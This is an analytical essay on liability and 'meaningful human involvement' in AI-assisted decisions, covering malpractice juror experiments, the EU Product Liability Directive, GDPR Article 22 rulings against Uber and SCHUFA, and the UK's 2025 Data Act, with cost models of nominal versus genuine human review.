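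Under the learned intermediary doctrine, a drug company that adequately warns the prescribing doctor has no separate duty to warn the patient. Etkin and Joralemon (2026), in *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*, think this older rule may also protect the developer of software that advises a clinician. If a chatbot advises patients directly, the reason for that protection disappears. A developer can therefore gain from having a clinician between the software and the patient, no matter how carefully she reads the output. The doctrine covers only failures to warn, though, so a patient could still claim that the design was defective. Tschider (2025), in *Healthcare AI's Unlearned Intermediaries*, expects courts' reliance on doctors' expertise to leave more patients without compensation.

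So the shield argument is stronger for developers than for deployers. The developer doesn't pay for the radiologist's time, and it may have a defence if she misses something. The hospital employs and pays her, and is normally liable for her mistakes.

If the hospital has liability insurance, its insurer pays the patient up to the limit of the policy and recovers the money through premiums. Htin argues that insurers can improve safety this way, because a firm will adopt any precaution that costs less than it saves in premiums. But the insurer has to know which hospitals review carefully. If it charges the same whether radiologists spend five seconds or ten minutes on a scan, giving them more time saves the hospital nothing on its premium until claims change the price.

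### Jurors and the doctor who overrides the AI

Some legal scholars expected malpractice law to discourage doctors from following AI advice, especially when it departed from standard treatment. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested this in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), using answers collected from 1,356 American adults in March 2020. Each participant read about a doctor treating ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard chemotherapy dose or one five times as large, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. In every version, the treatment harmed the patient. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

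Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included the physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts the courts appoint.

| Dose the doctor gave | Tobia and colleagues, US adults | Tacconelli and colleagues, US adults | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
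| Standard, as the AI advised | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard, against the AI's advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Non-standard, as the AI advised | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard, against the AI's advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

In the 2020 experiment, agreeing with the AI raised a doctor's rating by 1.22 points whichever dose she gave, while giving the standard dose raised it by 0.68. In the newer American sample, agreement raised the rating by 0.42 points. The two studies used different survey panels, so attitudes may have changed less than the drop from 1.22 to 0.42 suggests. In all four samples, the doctor who rejected advice to give the standard dose received the lowest rating.

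Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues in which more than 1,300 people judged radiologists who had missed an abnormality. In the case of a missed brain bleed, just over 56% sided with the patient when the story mentioned no AI, compared with half when the AI had also missed the bleed and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it. Telling participants how often the AI's "clear" results were wrong reduced the share who blamed a radiologist for agreeing with it from half to a third.

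These percentages allow a rough calculation of when following the AI is legally safer than overriding it. Suppose a doctor must choose between the AI's recommendation and her own, and a mistake either way would do the same harm. Suppose also that she has a 75% chance of losing in court if she overrides an AI that was right, and 50% if she follows one that was wrong. If the AI is right with probability *a*, her chance of losing is 0.75*a* if she overrides it and 0.5(1 − *a*) if she follows it. Following is safer for her whenever *a* is above 40%, so she would protect herself by agreeing with the AI even if she were 59% sure it was wrong.

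If she were 80% sure, overriding would be safer, so the pressure to agree matters mainly in close cases. That pressure is probably stronger when the AI raises an alarm. A radiologist who dismisses a correct alarm faces a lawsuit, while following a false one mostly burdens the patient and whoever pays for the extra tests. Grayson Baird, who worked on the radiology experiments, said of the lawsuits, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you."

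Having the radiologist read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result can remove much of this penalty. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a follow-up experiment from March 2026 with 282 participants, again about a bleed that the AI had flagged and the radiologist had missed. Nearly 75% found that she had failed in her duty of care if she had read the scan only after seeing the AI's result, compared with 53% if she had also read it beforehand. With 53% in place of 75%, the calculation above favours following the AI only when it is at least about 49% likely to be right, which is close to neutral.

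Reading the scan first might also improve the review, since the radiologist forms a view before the AI can influence her. But the participants read that she had interpreted the scan twice, and had no reason to doubt it. A hospital could record two readings that each took five seconds, and unless the patient's lawyer obtained the timings, the second entry might impress a jury almost as much as a careful second reading.

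All of these studies used short written stories in which the harm had already happened. The participants didn't deliberate with other jurors or hear competing experts. Most real malpractice claims settle before trial, though likely verdicts influence what the two sides settle for. The direction of the results is more reliable than the exact percentages.

### The European rules

European Union countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the revised Product Liability Directive into national law. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product and makes the manufacturer strictly liable for defects in products that reach the market after that date. According to Htin, if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the victim to prove that the product caused the harm, courts must presume that it did, and the developer must rebut the presumption.

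The Directive also weakens the liability shield. Under Article 13, a third party's mistake doesn't reduce a manufacturer's liability to the victim, even if it contributed to the harm. If defective software and a careless radiologist together injured the patient, the patient could claim the full amount from the developer, which could then try to recover part of it from the hospital. The developer might still argue that the software wasn't defective because it was designed for use with a human check.

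But the Directive covers only death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. It would help the patient with brain damage but not the plumber whom a bank wrongly refused a loan, because his loss is purely financial. The law scholar Christine Wendehorst describes liability for AI's risks to fundamental rights, rather than safety, as largely uncharted.

A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to sue for negligence by letting courts order firms to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault caused the AI's output. Botero Arcila (2024), in *AI liability in Europe*, examined how the two directives would work together in cases such as a hiring tool that discriminates under the supervision of a human resources professional. She argued that the AI Act needs accompanying liability rules because it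 gives injured people few ways to seek compensation. In February 2025 the European Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal, so negligence claims against deployers still depend mainly on national law.

Marnie Morella Silva Urdaneta proposes a way for courts in Spain and France to handle such claims. The abstract of her article appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Silva Urdaneta on Effective Human Oversight and Fault-Based Civil Liability* (2026). She argues that a court should ask whether the reviewer had a real capacity to control the decision and whether the reviewer used it. That capacity requires access to the relevant information, an understanding of how the system works, a real opportunity to contradict it and the power to intervene.

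If the reviewer lacked that capacity, the court would look for whoever controlled the relevant conditions rather than automatically holding the deployer or the developer liable. A manager who gave a clerk five seconds per file would be at fault for the plumber's refusal, but the clerk would be at fault if she had ten minutes and chose to use five seconds. The victim would still have to prove causation, possibly through the loss of a chance.

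The bank might well pay in both cases, since it is usually liable for the acts of both managers and clerks. The proposal would matter more where the reviewer is a contractor or faces a claim in her own name, and it would also require evidence of how the firm organised its reviews. Silva Urdaneta treats records as proof of control, not as control itself, so a firm could not rely on a signature alone.

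### What liability rewards

Liability gives a firm the strongest reason to review carefully when the firm pays for most of the harm and a court can tell a careful review from a glance. A hospital with employed radiologists and detailed timing logs comes fairly close to meeting both conditions. Even then, the incentive depends heavily on the size of the injury. Suppose the lender's error and detection rates apply, every victim sues, and half of them win. Reviewing a case for ten minutes instead of glancing at it would save about €5,900 in expected damages if each error did €1 million of harm, but only about €18 if it did €3,000. If only one victim in ten sued over the smaller loss, the saving would fall to less than €2, against a cost of about €10.

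A reviewer who faces personal blame is better off having agreed with the AI if jurors later learn that it was right. Her employer may share this incentive to agree, because it pays if she loses the case. Even a careful review can therefore end in a bad decision, since she may see a problem with the AI's advice and still follow it.

When a court or an insurer accepts documentation as proof of care, it is a firm's cheapest protection, as in De Chiara and colleagues' model of checks made only to shift liability. Strict liability for deployers would remove most of the benefit of documentation, since a firm would owe the same damages whether or not its paperwork was in order. The new European rules put strict liability mainly on developers, but deployers run the reviews, and most of them remain under fault-based rules.

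## What have courts and regulators accepted as human involvement under GDPR Article 22?

A firm can avoid Article 22 by adding a person to its decisions, but only if that person's involvement is meaningful. Courts and regulators have had to work out what counts as meaningful since the GDPR began to apply in May 2018. Their decisions also test one premise of the incentive argument, that authorities catch a firm with no reviewer more reliably than one whose reviewer doesn't read the files.

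### How the rule works

*Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) breaks Article 22's main rule into four conditions: (1) there is a decision, (2) it is based solely on (3) automated processing of personal data, and (4) it has legal or similarly significant effects. A ruling on a pension has legal effects, and a bank's refusal of credit has similarly significant ones.

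If all four conditions hold, the firm may make the decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's interests, or if the person has explicitly consented. The firm must also tell people that it makes such decisions and give them meaningful information about the logic involved. If it relies on the contract or on consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. Tighter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin.

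If a clerk has a meaningful part in refusing the plumber, Article 22 does not apply. The bank needs no exception and does not have to review the decision again, though the rest of the GDPR still covers his data. Many other laws use the same threshold. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green counted 20 policies that restrict "solely" automated decisions.

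The invented lender with 100,000 decisions a year would save roughly €1,667 a year by using nominal review to keep its decisions from being "solely" automated. Suppose it instead automates openly under the contract exception and gives a ten-minute review, costing €10, to every applicant who asks for one. If 1% ask, the reviews cost €10,000 a year, compared with €8,333 for having clerks click through every decision in five seconds. If fewer than about 833 applicants ask, nominal review saves nothing.

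If no exception applies, the lender may not automate the decision, so it has to choose between substantive review for €1,000,000 and nominal review for €8,333. Article 22 therefore gives a firm the most reason to use nominal review when no exception fits its business, because when one does, open automation costs about the same as nominal review and carries less legal risk.

### The European test

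The Article 29 Working Party, the joint advisory body of the EU's data protection authorities, addressed nominal review in its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017, revised February 2018), known to lawyers as WP251. Under the guidelines, a firm can't avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. If an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any actual influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated.

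The Working Party said that oversight counts as human involvement only if it is meaningful and not a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The Working Party also told firms that when they assess a system's risks, they should record how much human involvement there is and at what stage.

A clerk who confirms refusals in five seconds would fail this test. But the Working Party set no minimum review time per case or minimum override rate, and its guidelines don't bind courts. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that the required level of involvement remains unclear and that it is almost impossible for an outsider to prove that a human really made a decision.

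Article 5 of the GDPR requires the firm to show that it follows the regulation's basic principles, and the main court case on nominal review depended on what the firm could show. If applicants had to prove that a review was nominal, the test would protect hardly anyone.

### Uber's risk team

Between 2018 and 2020, Uber deactivated the accounts of four drivers from Britain and Portugal for alleged fraud. Uber runs its European business from Amsterdam, so the drivers sued there. They argued that software had in effect dismissed them.

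Uber replied that its software only flagged suspicious patterns, such as a driver repeatedly cancelling rides within a short time. The software applied dozens of rules to find these patterns, and a specialised risk team then investigated. According to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, Uber deactivated a driver only if two members of the team agreed. The Amsterdam District Court accepted this account in March 2021. In Computer Weekly's *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers*, an Uber spokesperson said the court had confirmed "meaningful human involvement".

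(A different ruling from the same court, in February 2021, had gone against Uber. It concerned six other drivers, and the court ordered Uber to reinstate them. But Uber never appeared, and told ITV News, in *Dutch court orders Uber to reinstate six drivers fired for app fraud* (2021), that it hadn't known about the case. A default judgment of this kind says nothing about the quality of anyone's review.)

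The four drivers appealed, and on 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found for three of them. It held that human involvement in Uber's decisions had not been shown to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". It therefore found that the decisions were solely automated and that Uber had infringed Article 22.

Several gaps in Uber's evidence led to that result:

- Uber did not explain how its employees had influenced the decisions, according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's summary.
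- It did not make clear what qualifications or knowledge the employees had, in a passage that TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling* quotes in translation.
- It had not contacted the three drivers or given them a chance to respond.
- It offered no examples or figures of cases in which the team had spoken to a driver after a temporary block and only then decided whether to make the block permanent. This point comes from WageIndicator's *April 2023*.

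(The last of these summaries ends by reporting that every case involved meaningful human intervention. That can't be right for the three drivers who won, and both BDK Advokati and the legal scholar Sümeyye Elif Biber describe the opposite finding.)

Uber's own documents also weakened its case. Biber (2024) notes in *Between Humans and Machines* that the company's privacy statement described the deactivation of users identified as fraudulent as an automated decision. The messages to the drivers also mentioned no specific conduct, although a person who had investigated a driver for fraud could presumably have said what the driver had done.

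The Court of Appeal found only that Uber hadn't shown that the employees in Kraków did more than click through the files. Putting that burden on the company weakens the incentive argument, which assumes that nominal review is hard to prove. A driver doesn't need to prove very much if raising the question is enough to make the company produce timings, qualifications and examples.

Under Uber's internal protocols, the risk team had to look at facts beyond the software's output before confirming fraud. The lower court was satisfied that there were two reviewers who had to agree, much as Edelman found American judges were satisfied by the existence of equal opportunity offices. The appeal court wanted to know what the reviewers had actually done. An Uber spokesperson said the company was disappointed that the court "did not recognise the robust processes we have in place".

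### The driver who had an interview

The third of the four drivers lost. Nobody disputed that Uber had interviewed him in person before deactivating his account, and Uber's message to him described the behaviour at issue. The Court of Appeal considered this enough to make actual human intervention plausible.

An interview is better evidence of human involvement than a name on a form, because the driver can confirm that it took place and can give the company information the software doesn't have. But it doesn't prove that his answers could have changed the decision. At the invented lender's wages, a ten-minute interview costs €10, the same as a ten-minute review of the file. A company that had already made its decision would save no staff time by holding a sham interview instead of a proper review, so it would have little reason to do so unless it wanted to avoid reversing itself.

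Because of the interview, the driver also lost his right to an explanation. The court held that people can demand information about a system's logic only when the decision is solely automated. Metikoš (2023) criticises this reading in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("Explain it to me one more time"), pointing out that an algorithm may play a crucial part even when a human makes the final decision, and that the person affected then has just as much interest in an explanation. In 2020, Austria's data protection authority had granted a request for an explanation even though the decision was not fully automated.

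So on the Dutch reading, a human reviewer lets a firm keep its algorithm secret. An October 2023 ruling against Uber made it clearer how much that matters to a firm. According to the drivers' union ADCU, in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, the appeal court had ordered Uber to explain two dismissals, and Uber described only the human review, which the court had already found to be symbolic. The District Court ordered it to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day of non-compliance. The judge thought Uber might be withholding information to avoid giving insight into its business model.

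Staff costs can't explain that choice, because Uber was paying for reviewers, lawyers and, by then, the delay. It had told the courts that disclosure would help fraudsters and competitors, and may have believed it. A reviewer whose presence protects a trade secret can be worth far more to a firm than the review costs.

In two further judgments on the same day, the Court of Appeal considered decisions that Uber and its rival Ola made about their drivers' everyday work. It found that Uber's automatic matching of drivers to passengers affected drivers significantly, although the District Court had agreed with Uber in 2021 that it didn't. It also treated pricing, driver ratings and Ola's "fraud probability scores" as automated decisions. Each Uber fare is a small matter, the court reasoned, but successive pricing decisions determine what a driver can earn.

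An employee couldn't consider each matching or pricing decision before the passenger gave up waiting, so a firm can't realistically use even nominal review for them and has to rely on one of the exceptions in Article 22. WIE International, a Dutch foundation, has since brought a collective claim over Uber's automated pay and ride allocation on behalf of everyone who has driven for the company in any of seven countries since December 2020. No court has yet ruled on its allegations.

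### When the score is already the decision

The Uber judgment depended on evidence about what reviewers did. The EU's highest court has since given applicants a way to avoid relying on such evidence, in a case where nobody examined a reviewer's conduct.

SCHUFA is a private German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks. A woman known in the proceedings as OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA gave her a bad score. She asked the company to explain the score. It told her the score and outlined its method in general terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the actual decisions.

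If that answer had been right, SCHUFA could have refused to explain the score because it hadn't decided anything, and the lender couldn't have explained it because it didn't know how the score worked. The German court that heard OQ's case saw that this would leave her without an explanation, and asked the Court of Justice whether producing the score could itself be an automated decision.

Advocate General Pikamäe, who advised the Court of Justice of the EU, thought a credit score could itself be a solely automated decision. According to Biber, he argued that the score tends to predetermine the lender's decision, making that decision purely formal. The Court agreed in December 2023 in *OQ v Land Hessen*. It held that a score is a solely automated decision if the firm that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The Court relied on the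 German court's finding that a poor score leads a bank to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases.

Suppose the plumber's bank buys a SCHUFA score, and its clerk confirms a refusal whenever the score is low. Before the judgment, her signature placed the refusal outside Article 22. Now producing the score is itself the automated decision, and her later confirmation doesn't change that. SCHUFA therefore needs an exception under Article 22 to produce the score. It must also explain the score, so the plumber can get an explanation from the company that knows how it was calculated.

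This removes much of the value of a nominal reviewer, at least where one firm scores people and another acts on the score. The effect is less certain when a bank runs its own software, since the gap that worried the Court doesn't arise if a single firm has all the information. In December 2023, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court extended the reasoning to an organisation using its own software. The case concerned a system that the public employment service had built to rate job seekers' chances of finding work, with advisers making the final decision. The court held that the ratings could be automated decisions if they largely determined what the advisers did, and sent the case back for findings on whether they did.

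*Automation Bias in the AI Act* also argues that a firm could meet the AI Act's human oversight requirements and still be making automated decisions under Article 22, because the overseer may rely heavily on the system's output.

It is unclear how heavily a decision must rely on a score to count as relying on it "strongly". If the invented lender's reviewers never overturn a correct output, its error and detection rates imply that the final decision matches the software's in 98.8% of cases after careful review and in 99.98% after a glance. A judge who asked only whether refusals follow the score "in almost all cases" would therefore answer yes for both kinds of review.

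That would give firms no reason under Article 22 to review carefully, because a lender that spent €1,000,000 on real review would be in the same legal position as one that spent €8,333. To avoid this, a court would have to ask what else the clerk looked at and whether it could have changed her mind, and it would need the kind of evidence Uber failed to produce. The judgment makes this inquiry unnecessary only where everybody agrees that the score decides.

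### A stronger right to an explanation

Two later decisions added to the obligations of firms that automate decisions openly. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on a case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, another credit-scoring company. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract worth €10 a month because the company had automatically assessed her credit as too weak. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, so sending her a formula would not be enough.

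The Court also limited companies' ability to withhold explanations by citing trade secrets. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the disputed information to the regulator or the court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. Uber and Ola had already lost a similar argument in Amsterdam, where the appeal court found that a complete refusal to explain was disproportionate.

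In September 2025 Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 for not adequately explaining automated decisions to customers who asked for the reasons. The company's software had rejected credit card applications from several customers with good credit. The authority did not penalise the automation itself.

Both decisions help people whom software has refused, but they also give firms more reason to claim that a person made the refusal. If each explanation takes the invented lender half an hour of staff time, each request costs it €30 more. With 1,000 requests a year, open automation then costs €40,000 instead of €10,000, while the click-through clerks still cost €8,333. Whether a lender makes that claim depends on the *SCHUFA* judgment. A clerk may protect the lender from having to explain if the score is one input among several, but not if the score clearly settles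 the matter, in which case the firm or its scoring agency still owes the explanation.

### The €825 million fine

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, the largest penalty under Article 22. Reuters' *Netherlands* (2026) ranks it as the second-largest fine under the GDPR. The case began with a 2020 complaint from a French human rights group, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, on behalf of more than 170 drivers. Other parts of the complaint had already led to fines of €10 million, for failing to inform drivers, and €290 million, for sending data outside the EU.

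According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), Uber's software tracked drivers' behavior and passenger ratings between 2018 and 2022, and deactivated accounts for suspected fraud or low ratings. The French regulator, CNIL, worked with the Dutch one. Its notice *Automated decisions* (2026) says these were automated decisions because of the "complete absence of human intervention".

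Uber has said it will appeal. In a Reuters report carried by Euronext, it said that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it never made them permanent without human review. It also denied the regulator's finding that a computer had permanently removed drivers for low ratings. It called the fine disproportionate, partly because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

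That last figure is some evidence against the idea that firms skip review to save money. At €60 an hour, ten minutes on each of the 126 cases would have cost €1,260, and two hours on each about €15,000. If the regulator is right that nobody looked at these cases, the cost of staff time is very unlikely to have been the reason. Temporary suspensions for suspected fraud may be different, because there are probably many more of them and a company has good reason to stop a suspected fraudster before an employee is free to look at the file.

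In law, the fine should deter a firm from using nominal review as well as from having no reviewer, because a decision with a token reviewer is still solely automated. A firm could also read the Amsterdam appeal judgment as a warning that its reviewers will have to withstand questioning.

But the regulator penalised the temporary fraud suspensions and the removals for low ratings, where it found no human involvement, so it didn't have to judge anyone's review. CNIL's list of penalised decisions doesn't include the permanent fraud deactivations, where the appeal court had called the risk team's involvement symbolic. The Hamburg fine didn't depend on a careless reviewer either. The €584,000 that Uber had to pay in 2023 was for withholding information, not for the weak review.

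This pattern fits the premise that a missing reviewer is easier to punish than a careless one. But there are only a few cases, and the Dutch authority may have had other reasons for its choice, such as the scope of the original complaint. Still, for a compliance manager who read about the fine, the cheapest way to avoid the same situation would be to have someone click before each suspension takes effect. A regulator would probably have to fine a firm that had reviewers to get her to pay for ten minutes of attention instead.

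In July 2025 the Dutch data protection authority published guidance on meaningful human intervention, covering the reviewers, the technology and its design, the process and governance. An intervention should contribute to the decision and not be symbolic. The authority warns that time pressure or an unclear screen can undermine it, so a firm can fall short of meaningful intervention even if its reviewers are qualified and have the formal power to disagree.

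Those conditions are easier to inspect than a reviewer's state of mind. An official can divide a team's daily caseload by its working hours, or check whether the plumber's bank statements appear on the reviewer's screen. A caseload that leaves five seconds per file would be strong evidence of nominal review, even without proof that any particular clerk was careless. But the guidance is advice, and its effect on firms' costs depends on whether the authority ever bases a penalty on it.

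### The proposed change to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 itself as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. The amendment concerns the contract exception, which allows automated decisions that are "necessary" for a contract. The Working Party read that word strictly, so a firm can't rely on the exception if a less intrusive method would work just as well. A bank that could have had a clerk assess an applicant may therefore not be able to rely on it when software makes the decision. The Commission's text would allow the automated decision even if a person could have made it.

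The proposal would also replace the Article's opening, a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, with a list of the circumstances in which firms may make them. Business groups that support the proposal call this a clarification, since the three exceptions and the safeguards would remain. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, objects that it moves the provision away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. Pikamäe treated the existing Article as a general prohibition, which protects people even if they have never heard of it. The change could matter in doubtful cases, because a court that starts from a prohibition is more likely to read the exceptions narrowly.

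Neither side says much about nominal review, but the change would affect it. A lender sure that the contract exception applies would not need to pretend that a clerk decides. On the earlier figures, it could automate openly for about €10,000 a year plus the cost of explanations. A refused applicant would know that software had made the decision and could ask for human intervention, a right he doesn't have if the bank passes off a click as a human decision. The proposal might well be an improvement for applicants whose files lenders now click through.

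The new wording could harm applicants to a lender that now reviews decisions properly. If the lender pays €1,000,000 for substantive review only because it doubts that the exception covers it, the new wording would let it save about €990,000 by cutting most of its reviewers. The substantive review would have caught 1,200 errors a year, while 1,000 reviews on request would catch at most 1,000, and only if every request concerned a software error and every review found it. Whether the change would do more good than harm therefore depends on how many firms now review properly because of Article 22, which nobody seems to have counted.

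Britain has gone further and now permits most solely automated decisions by default, as *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) explains. The EU may not move in that direction at all. In February 2026 the member states' governments, meeting in the Council, began to discuss a compromise draft, the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026). The draft appears to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), published that March. The European Parliament must also agree before any version becomes law. If the Council's deletion survives, banks will still be unsure when they may rely on the contract exception, and they will still be tempted to avoid the question by having a clerk sign off on decisions.

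## What happens when the law permits fully automated decisions with safeguards?

Since 5 February 2026, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has let firms in Britain, including banks, leave most significant decisions entirely to software, as long as they give the people affected certain safeguards. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, calls this a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". If firms used nominal review to avoid the old restriction, they now have less reason to pay for it.

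The Act replaced the British version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Article 22A keeps the test of meaningful human involvement. Under the safeguards in Article 22C, the firm must tell the person about the decision and let him make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. So if a bank's software refuses the plumber by itself, the bank has to tell him, and he can ask for a person to look at his bank statements. The new Articles don't cover decisions that firms made before 5 February, so the old rule will still apply to disputes about those.

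A stricter rule applies if a decision relies even partly on sensitive data. Under Article 22B, software may then decide alone only in two situations. Either the person has explicitly consented to all of the processing behind the decision, or there is a substantial public interest and the decision is necessary for a contract or has a basis in law. (A firm also can't automate a significant decision if its legal ground for using the data is a "recognised legitimate interest", one of a set of pre-approved public purposes.)

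An employer whose hiring software takes account of a candidate's disability would find these conditions hard to meet, because the ICO considers consent unsuitable for most recruitment. That employer still has to choose between reading every file and pretending to, so the incentive for nominal review remains wherever software uses sensitive data and neither condition is met.

### What a nominal reviewer still buys

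Suppose the invented lender moves to Britain and uses no sensitive data. Under the old Article, if no exception fitted its business, clicking through applications would have cost €8,333 a year in staff time, €991,667 less than reviewing them properly. Now the lender can automate openly, which costs €40,000 a year if 1% of applicants ask for a review and an explanation. Clicking through applications would save only €31,667 a year compared with that.

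When the saving is smaller, a less likely fine is enough to outweigh it. For a €10 million fine, the lender would have to expect about a 0.3% chance of paying each year, compared with about 9.9% when the alternative was to read every file. (The earlier threshold of 6.4% was lower than 9.9% because it also counted the compensation that careful review would save.) The Act allows a fine of that size because it puts breaches of Articles 22B and 22C in the higher band, which has a maximum of £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is larger.

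But lenders still have some incentive to use nominal review. Article 22C applies only when a decision is solely automated, so a lender avoids all four safeguards if it claims that its clerks make the decisions. Applicants are also less likely to ask for another review if they believe that a person has already considered their case.

Compared with reviewing decisions on request, clicking through all of them saves more time when many people are likely to object. The ICO's *Key findings* on recruitment describe a company that receives around 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate roles. At five seconds each, a manager could click through all of them in about 14 hours. Ten-minute reviews on request would take longer than that if more than about 83 of the 9,900 rejected candidates asked for one. If 5% asked, the reviews would take 82.5 hours, which is still far less than the 1,667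 hours needed to spend ten minutes on every application.

The reform also permits a sensible compromise in which staff read only the cases that are hardest for the software and the lender openly automates the rest. Under the old Article, a lender without an exception would have had to have staff read the easy cases too, or pretend that they had.

As with the EU's proposed change, applicants lose protection if their lender used to read every file and now stops. Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, said in evidence reported by Computer Weekly that the Act had helped to "decimate" people's protections against automated decisions. How much protection applicants lost depends on how many firms were actually reading the files.

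### Employers that thought people were deciding

Many firms probably weren't applying the required safeguards in recruitment. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, published in March 2026, found that employers often mistook automated decisions for decision support. The regulator spoke to more than 30 employers for the report between March 2025 and January 2026.

Typically, hiring managers saw candidates' scores on a dashboard and manually chose who advanced. Employers considered this meaningful human involvement. But the ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates, and employers couldn't consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications. In the same hiring round, a manager might consider the successful candidate's answers but reject another candidate without reading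 theirs.

The cost argument predicts this pattern, since a bad hire, like a bad loan, usually costs a firm more than a wrong refusal. But a manager with thousands of applications and no knowledge of data protection law would also start at the top of the list. The pattern suggests that employers save effort on rejections, but it doesn't show that they do so because of Article 22.

These employers didn't think they were automating decisions, so they hadn't set up the safeguards the law requires. But the ICO found that many already had ordinary procedures for contesting a hiring decision and having a person review it. Those employers could have declared their automation at little extra cost, so saving money on safeguards doesn't explain their behaviour very well. They may have misunderstood the law, like the sincere compliance manager in the account of symbolic compliance, or never checked how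 their managers used the dashboard.

The employers volunteered, and the ICO describes the work as "not an audit or investigation". The ICO named no firms and didn't study what happened to candidates. Employers willing to talk to their regulator are probably more careful than most, so the problem could be worse elsewhere. The ICO cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% of 1,000 British recruitment and HR professionals automated rejections entirely.

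The conversations also ended just before the new Articles took effect, though Parliament had passed the Act in June 2025. So they can't show whether permission to automate reduces nominal review, but later surveys might. If firms avoided calling their decisions automated because of the old restriction, the share reporting automated decision-making (1% in 2024) should rise after February 2026, even among firms whose software hasn't changed.

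The ICO now expects employers either to apply the safeguards or to involve a person meaningfully in every decision about every candidate. It also wants employers that use human review to apply it consistently within each hiring stage. This seems to prevent recruiters from compromising by having staff read the hard cases and letting software handle the easy ones.

### What firms report about their own checking

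Other figures make human review look much more thorough. The ICO's draft impact assessment cites a government survey of organisations that use AI. In that survey, 84% said they checked the AI's outputs, 67% reported significant checking and 2% reported no oversight. The survey covered AI in general, including uses that involve no decisions about people.

Even for decisions about people, we can't tell from such answers how good the checking is. The invented lender could truthfully report that it checks every output even if its clerks spend only five seconds on each. "Significant" might mean checking many outputs or spending a long time on a few, and the person answering the survey may not know how long reviewers take. The employers in the recruitment study would presumably have reported checking too, since they told the regulator that their managers reviewed the scores.

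The impact assessment nevertheless takes firms' descriptions largely at face value. It attributes the low reported rate of automated decision-making to human involvement in many systems, although the recruitment findings from the same month suggest that employers often wrongly claim such involvement. It also cites Bank of England figures for 2024, when 75% of British financial firms used AI and 55% of their AI applications involved some automated decision-making. Only 2% of those automated uses were fully autonomous. The rest could include both underwriters who read the file and underwriters who approve the system's output without reading it.

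### The regulator's test

A firm that claims human involvement has to meet the test in Article 22A, which the ICO interprets in draft guidance of 31 March 2026. The ICO expects reviewers to have the necessary time, training and authority, and firms to record how the reviewer took part in the decision. In the draft's example, a human resources manager reviews an employee's clocking-in data and then decides to issue a warning for lateness. The ICO considers her involvement meaningful even though an automated system raised the issue.

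Anyone applying the test must also consider how far the decision relies on profiling, meaning the automated assessment of someone's characteristics or behaviour. The ICO includes this because reviewers often find profiles hard to explain or challenge. This requirement is weaker than the Court of Justice's *SCHUFA* ruling, which came after Brexit and doesn't bind British courts. A British bank that relies heavily on a credit score can expect closer questions about its clerk's role, but it may still be able to show that she made the decision.

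The Act sets a much easier test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". A clerk with five seconds and a "reject" button has that opportunity. Because Parliament wrote a different test for firms, a court has good reason to require more of them than an opportunity to intervene.

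Article 22D lets ministers make regulations, with Parliament's approval, that specify which types of case do and don't count as having meaningful human involvement. They could use this power to exclude reviews that are too quick to be meaningful. They could also accept a checklist to give firms certainty, but then a nominal review that met every item on it would become lawful.

The consultation on the draft guidance closed on 29 May 2026, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. No final version had appeared by 13 November, when the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the guidance as forthcoming. The ICO also plans a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, and asked for evidence on AI agents by 20 November to inform the code, according to Rijo's *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (2026).

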